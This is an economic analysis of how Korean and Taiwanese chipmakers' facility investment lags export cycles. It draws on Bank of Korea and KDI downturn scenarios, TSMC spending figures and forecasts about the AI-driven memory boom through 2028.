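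Late deliveries probably delayed the 2022 peak in Korean facility investment. Toolmakers were short of parts in the first half of the year and delivered many machines late. Facility investment rose strongly in the third quarter, when chip exports were already falling, and again in the fourth. It then dropped about 5% in the first quarter of 2023. Some of the three-quarter lag therefore came from Korean chipmakers waiting for tools they had ordered during the boom.

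If both corrections are right, the underlying lag from exports to facility investment was between zero and three quarters. Neither downturn shows a lag of a full year. Chipmakers now wait longer for equipment, which could lengthen the lag.

Whether facility investment fell in 2023 depends on the official series used. It rose by about 1% in the national accounts but fell by about 5% in Statistics Korea's monthly index. GDP forecasts use the national accounts and monthly news reports use the index, so in a mild downturn the two could differ on whether investment had fallen.

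The recovery was also uneven. The Bank of Korea counted the current chip expansion as 40 months old in July 2026, longer than the average of earlier ones (홍, 2026, *한은 "아직 반도체 고점 아니다⋯내년까지 경기 확장 전망"*). That puts its start around March 2023, when SK hynix was still in the middle of its deepest cut in payments for plant and equipment. Those payments nearly doubled the next year.

### Taiwan after 2022

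Taiwan's exports began to fall in September 2022, and its fixed investment, which had grown in 2022, shrank by almost a tenth in 2023. In the annual figures, investment and exports fell in the same year, as they did in Korea.

TSMC, the largest investor on the island, took longer:

| TSMC, $ billion | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 56.8 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 90.1 |
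| Capital spending | 30.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 29.8 |

TSMC's revenue dipped in 2023 and rose 30% in 2024 on AI orders, but its capital spending was still slipping in 2024, a lag of about a year at the trough. There was no lag at the peak, because TSMC cut its 2022 budget in October of that year from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. It attributed around half of the cut to late tools. The figures include plants in Arizona and Japan, so spending in Taiwan may have fallen further.

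Taiwan also shows how other investment can hide a downturn. In 2019, when memory makers in Korea were cutting back, Taiwanese fixed investment grew by about a tenth. TSMC was buying tools for new generations of chips, and other manufacturers were moving production home from China to avoid American tariffs.

Official forecasts of this boom have been unreliable. In December 2025, Taiwan's central bank expected the island's AI suppliers to keep adding capacity in 2026 and the economy to grow by 3.67% (中央銀行, 2025). The suppliers have kept adding capacity, but the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research now expects growth of more than 10%.

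### Korean factory investment at the end of 2026

Korean facility investment is still rising quickly. Each month's figures below come from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), as reported in NewsTomato's *KDI "반도체발 경기 개선세에도 소비 회복 더뎌"* (2026) and by 서:

| Change on a year earlier | July | August | September | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility investment | +24.6% | +16.1% | +10.1% | – |
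| Investment in chipmaking equipment | – | +107.7% | +68.9% | – |
| Imports of chipmaking equipment | – | – | – | +59.1% |

September had 2.5 fewer working days because of the autumn holiday, so the first row doesn't necessarily mark the start of a slowdown. After seasonal adjustment, facility investment rose 5.3% that month. It also grew 4.1% between the second and third quarters, according to 财联社's *韩央行警告* (2026).

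Chipmaking equipment is clearly holding up total equipment investment. Investment in transport equipment fell 16.4% in September, and investment in non-chip machinery grew much more slowly than investment in chip tools. Chip tool imports in October were an early sign that chipmakers were still accepting deliveries. Private orders for factories and warehouses, which include chip plants, were also growing.

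KDI expects this to continue:

| KDI forecast, growth | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exports | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Facility investment | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Construction investment | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In KDI's (2026) forecast, export growth slows by more than growth in facility investment, and construction picks up partly because of chip plants. The forecast assumes that AI infrastructure spending stays strong, so although this pattern looks a little like a delay, it doesn't show what happens when that spending weakens. KDI warns that growth could fall sharply if American companies delay or cut data centres, or if they find it harder to borrow.

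A cut in chipmakers' investment would have a large effect in Korea. Information technology firms account for 46% of manufacturing facility investment, according to a Bank of Korea study described by 홍 (2026) in *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*. If these firms cut their investment by a third, total manufacturing facility investment would fall by about 15% unless other industries invested more.

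### The Bank of Korea's scenarios

The Bank of Korea has published three versions of a chip downturn since August:

| 2026 | What goes wrong | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | AI earns money more slowly, borrowing costs rise and big technology companies slow their investment | 0.4 points lower | – |
| October | American technology companies slow their spending and Korean chip prices fall 10% | 0.4 points lower | – |
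| November | AI investment is delayed, finance tightens and Chinese memory makers expand | 3.4% instead of 4.1% | 2.1% instead of 3.0% |

The August scenario, from 임 and 이 (2026), *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"*, also took 0.1 points off growth in 2026. 冯 reports that the October version, a written reply to Ahn Do-geol, a member of parliament, added that chip exports in 2027 could be $50–100 billion lower than forecast. Both versions give the same effect on growth, so the October reply may only restate the August scenario with export figures added.

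Most of October's export loss seems to come from lower prices. If Korea would otherwise export about $500 billion of chips in 2027, half of a $1 trillion export total, a 10% price cut would reduce export revenue by $50 billion. The small effect on real GDP also suggests this, because real GDP measures quantities. Chips and other electronics made up about a fifth of nominal GDP in the first half of 2026, so even if the whole 0.4-point loss came from that sector, its output would be only about 2% lower than forecast. The Bank therefore appears to expect memory makers to accept lower prices and keep their production lines at capacity. Production would barely fall in such a slowdown, but the companies would have much less money for new plants.

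November's scenario is more severe. According to *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026), memory prices would be 15% below the Bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below in 2028. Exports would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027 and stay around $900 billion in 2028. GDP would be about 0.7% below the main forecast in 2027 and 1.5% below in 2028.

The shock grows between 2027 and 2028, so the larger loss in 2028 does not establish that the damage takes a year to arrive. The gap in memory prices more than triples over that period, and new Chinese factories take time to add supply regardless of what AI companies do. In past booms, the leading memory makers increased output when newcomers threatened to enter, which held prices down. This time prices have risen despite extra supply, and Chinese firms are entering. Measuring the delay would require a scenario with only the AI shock, held at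 the same size in both years.

Some of the extra loss could also come from how statisticians calculate growth. They weight each industry's real growth by its share of nominal GDP in the year before:

contribution to growth = share of nominal GDP in the previous year × real growth this year

An industry that grows 10% adds one percentage point to GDP growth if its share of GDP is 10%, and two points if its share is 20%. Soaring chip prices raised the share of information technology manufacturing from 9% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026, which is one reason the Bank raised its 2027 forecast, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"*. So the price boom of 2026 adds to measured growth a year later even if no factory responds late, and a fall in chip output after a boom year would be weighted by the industry's share in the boom year. Park Chang-hyun, who leads the Bank's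 forecasting team, thinks the share would stay in the mid-teens even if chip prices fell.

The scenario losses are small compared with the Bank's own revisions. 이 (2026) reports in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'* that the Bank raised its 2027 growth forecast from 1.8% in February to 4.1% by November. The new main forecast is higher than August's optimistic scenario of 3.5%. Even with all three shocks, 2027 growth would exceed the 2.9% that the Bank forecast in August without any shocks. Private forecasts differ just as widely. Lee (2026), in *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*, gives forecasts of 3.4% from Barclays and 2.9% from Nomura. Nomura's main forecast is half a point lower than the Bank's forecast with all three shocks.

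### The investment behind the GDP figures

홍's report on the November scenario gives GDP, exports and memory prices but doesn't show how facility investment would change over time. The GDP figures can't be used to infer it, because Korean chipmakers import many of their tools and cancelling an order for an imported tool barely changes GDP.

A rough calculation shows how much investment could fall unseen. Suppose facility investment is 9% of GDP, manufacturers account for half of it, and 70% of chip tools come from abroad. Using the Bank's 46% share, facility investment by information technology firms is then about 2.1% of GDP:

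fall in facility investment if those firms cut by a third = 0.5 × 0.46 × 33% ≈ 8%

direct loss of GDP = 2.1% × 33% × 0.3 ≈ 0.2%

An 8% fall would cancel all the growth KDI expects in facility investment in 2027, but it would directly reduce GDP by only about a quarter of the loss in the Bank's November scenario for that year. The published GDP path is consistent with investment falling early, late or hardly at all.

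In its main forecast, the Bank expects strong investment, with chipmakers adding capacity for high-bandwidth memory in 2027 and new chip plants and data centres supporting construction. A finance ministry would need the same detail for the downturn, with facility investment given by quarter, chip tools shown separately, and each of the three shocks treated on its own.

### Thieliant's forecast for 2028

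Thieliant comes closest to forecasting the investment itself. In August he said Korea's chip boom could lose momentum within two years. He expected the American AI investment boom to cool in 2028 and thought this might lead Korean chipmakers to cut capital spending, because their industry is so cyclical. This account comes from 金融界's *凯投宏观：韩国半导体繁荣预计两年内失去动能* (2026), a short AI-generated news summary, so its wording may be inexact.

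AI spending is forecast to weaken first and Korean investment to follow, but the length of the delay is unclear. If the boom fades by August 2028, as his two-year horizon suggests, chipmakers would have to cut investment within months of the AI slowdown. If he meant only that they would start cutting at some point afterwards, the fall could come in 2029. Vicky Redwood's forecast that AI investment will fall in 2028 comes from the same firm, so the two forecasts are not independent support for that date.

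The precedent for the faster version is the investment cut that SK hynix announced in October 2022 and carried out the next year. If Samsung and SK hynix announced similar cuts in mid-2028, tools already on order would keep facility investment up for part of that year, and most of the effect would appear in their 2029 budgets.

### What has changed since 2022

Chipmakers have longer contracts than in either earlier downturn. These contracts make a sudden drop in volumes less likely in the first year, but they protect new plants less.

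*AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026) reports that Jim Handy, who runs the research firm Objective Analysis, thinks memory prices could return to their 2024 levels if hyperscalers cut back. Shares in Samsung and SK hynix had already fallen by about a third in the three months to November 20. Lee's December article on the two chipmakers reports that the rating agency Korea Investors Service is more optimistic and expects both companies' earnings to stay strong even if AI spending slows. Both could be right about 2027, because Handy's forecast depends on hyperscalers cutting back, and the agency doesn't expect a cut to do much damage that soon.

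Korea has also announced far more factories. In June the government set out a plan to double the country's capacity to make DRAM within five years, or about 15% growth a year, according to The Business Times' *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (2026). Samsung and SK hynix together plan to invest 800 trillion won in the southwest, but Thieliant noted that they had given no timetable. They could therefore delay the investment at little cost. Projects like these might keep the government and local suppliers hopeful through a slump, but only plants under construction would keep investment up, and even construction can stop for a year, as it did at M15X.

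Chipmakers now have much more money to finish the projects they start. The Bank of Korea estimates that companies will keep 328 trillion won of the extra income from the chip boom, investing about 62 trillion (19%) this year and saving the other 266 trillion. The Bank thinks companies could invest this money in factories sooner than they did the windfall from cheap oil in 2015 and 2016, most of which they didn't invest because demand was weak. But a chip slump would weaken demand again. Samsung's behaviour in 2023 suggests that a rich company may keep building through a glut, and SK hynix will be much richer in the next glut than it was in the last.

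Smaller suppliers have less protection. The Bank of Korea raised its policy rate to 3.25% in November (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). iM Securities had not expected that level until the first half of 2027. A parts maker that borrows to expand is therefore already paying more interest, while orders are still strong.

Chipmakers' greater dependence on a few buyers is the change most likely to shorten the delay. In 2018, Samsung and SK hynix sold memory to phone and computer makers as well as cloud companies, and those customers didn't all plan their purchases around the same forecast. If hyperscalers buy 30% of a chipmaker's output and cut their orders by 40%, its sales volume falls by 12%, and it might still want most of the tools it planned to buy. If they buy 60%, the same cut reduces its volume by 24%, and other customers would have to increase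 their purchases by 60% to make up for it. A chipmaker in that position learns about the slowdown directly from a few customers and can postpone its own tool purchases the same month.
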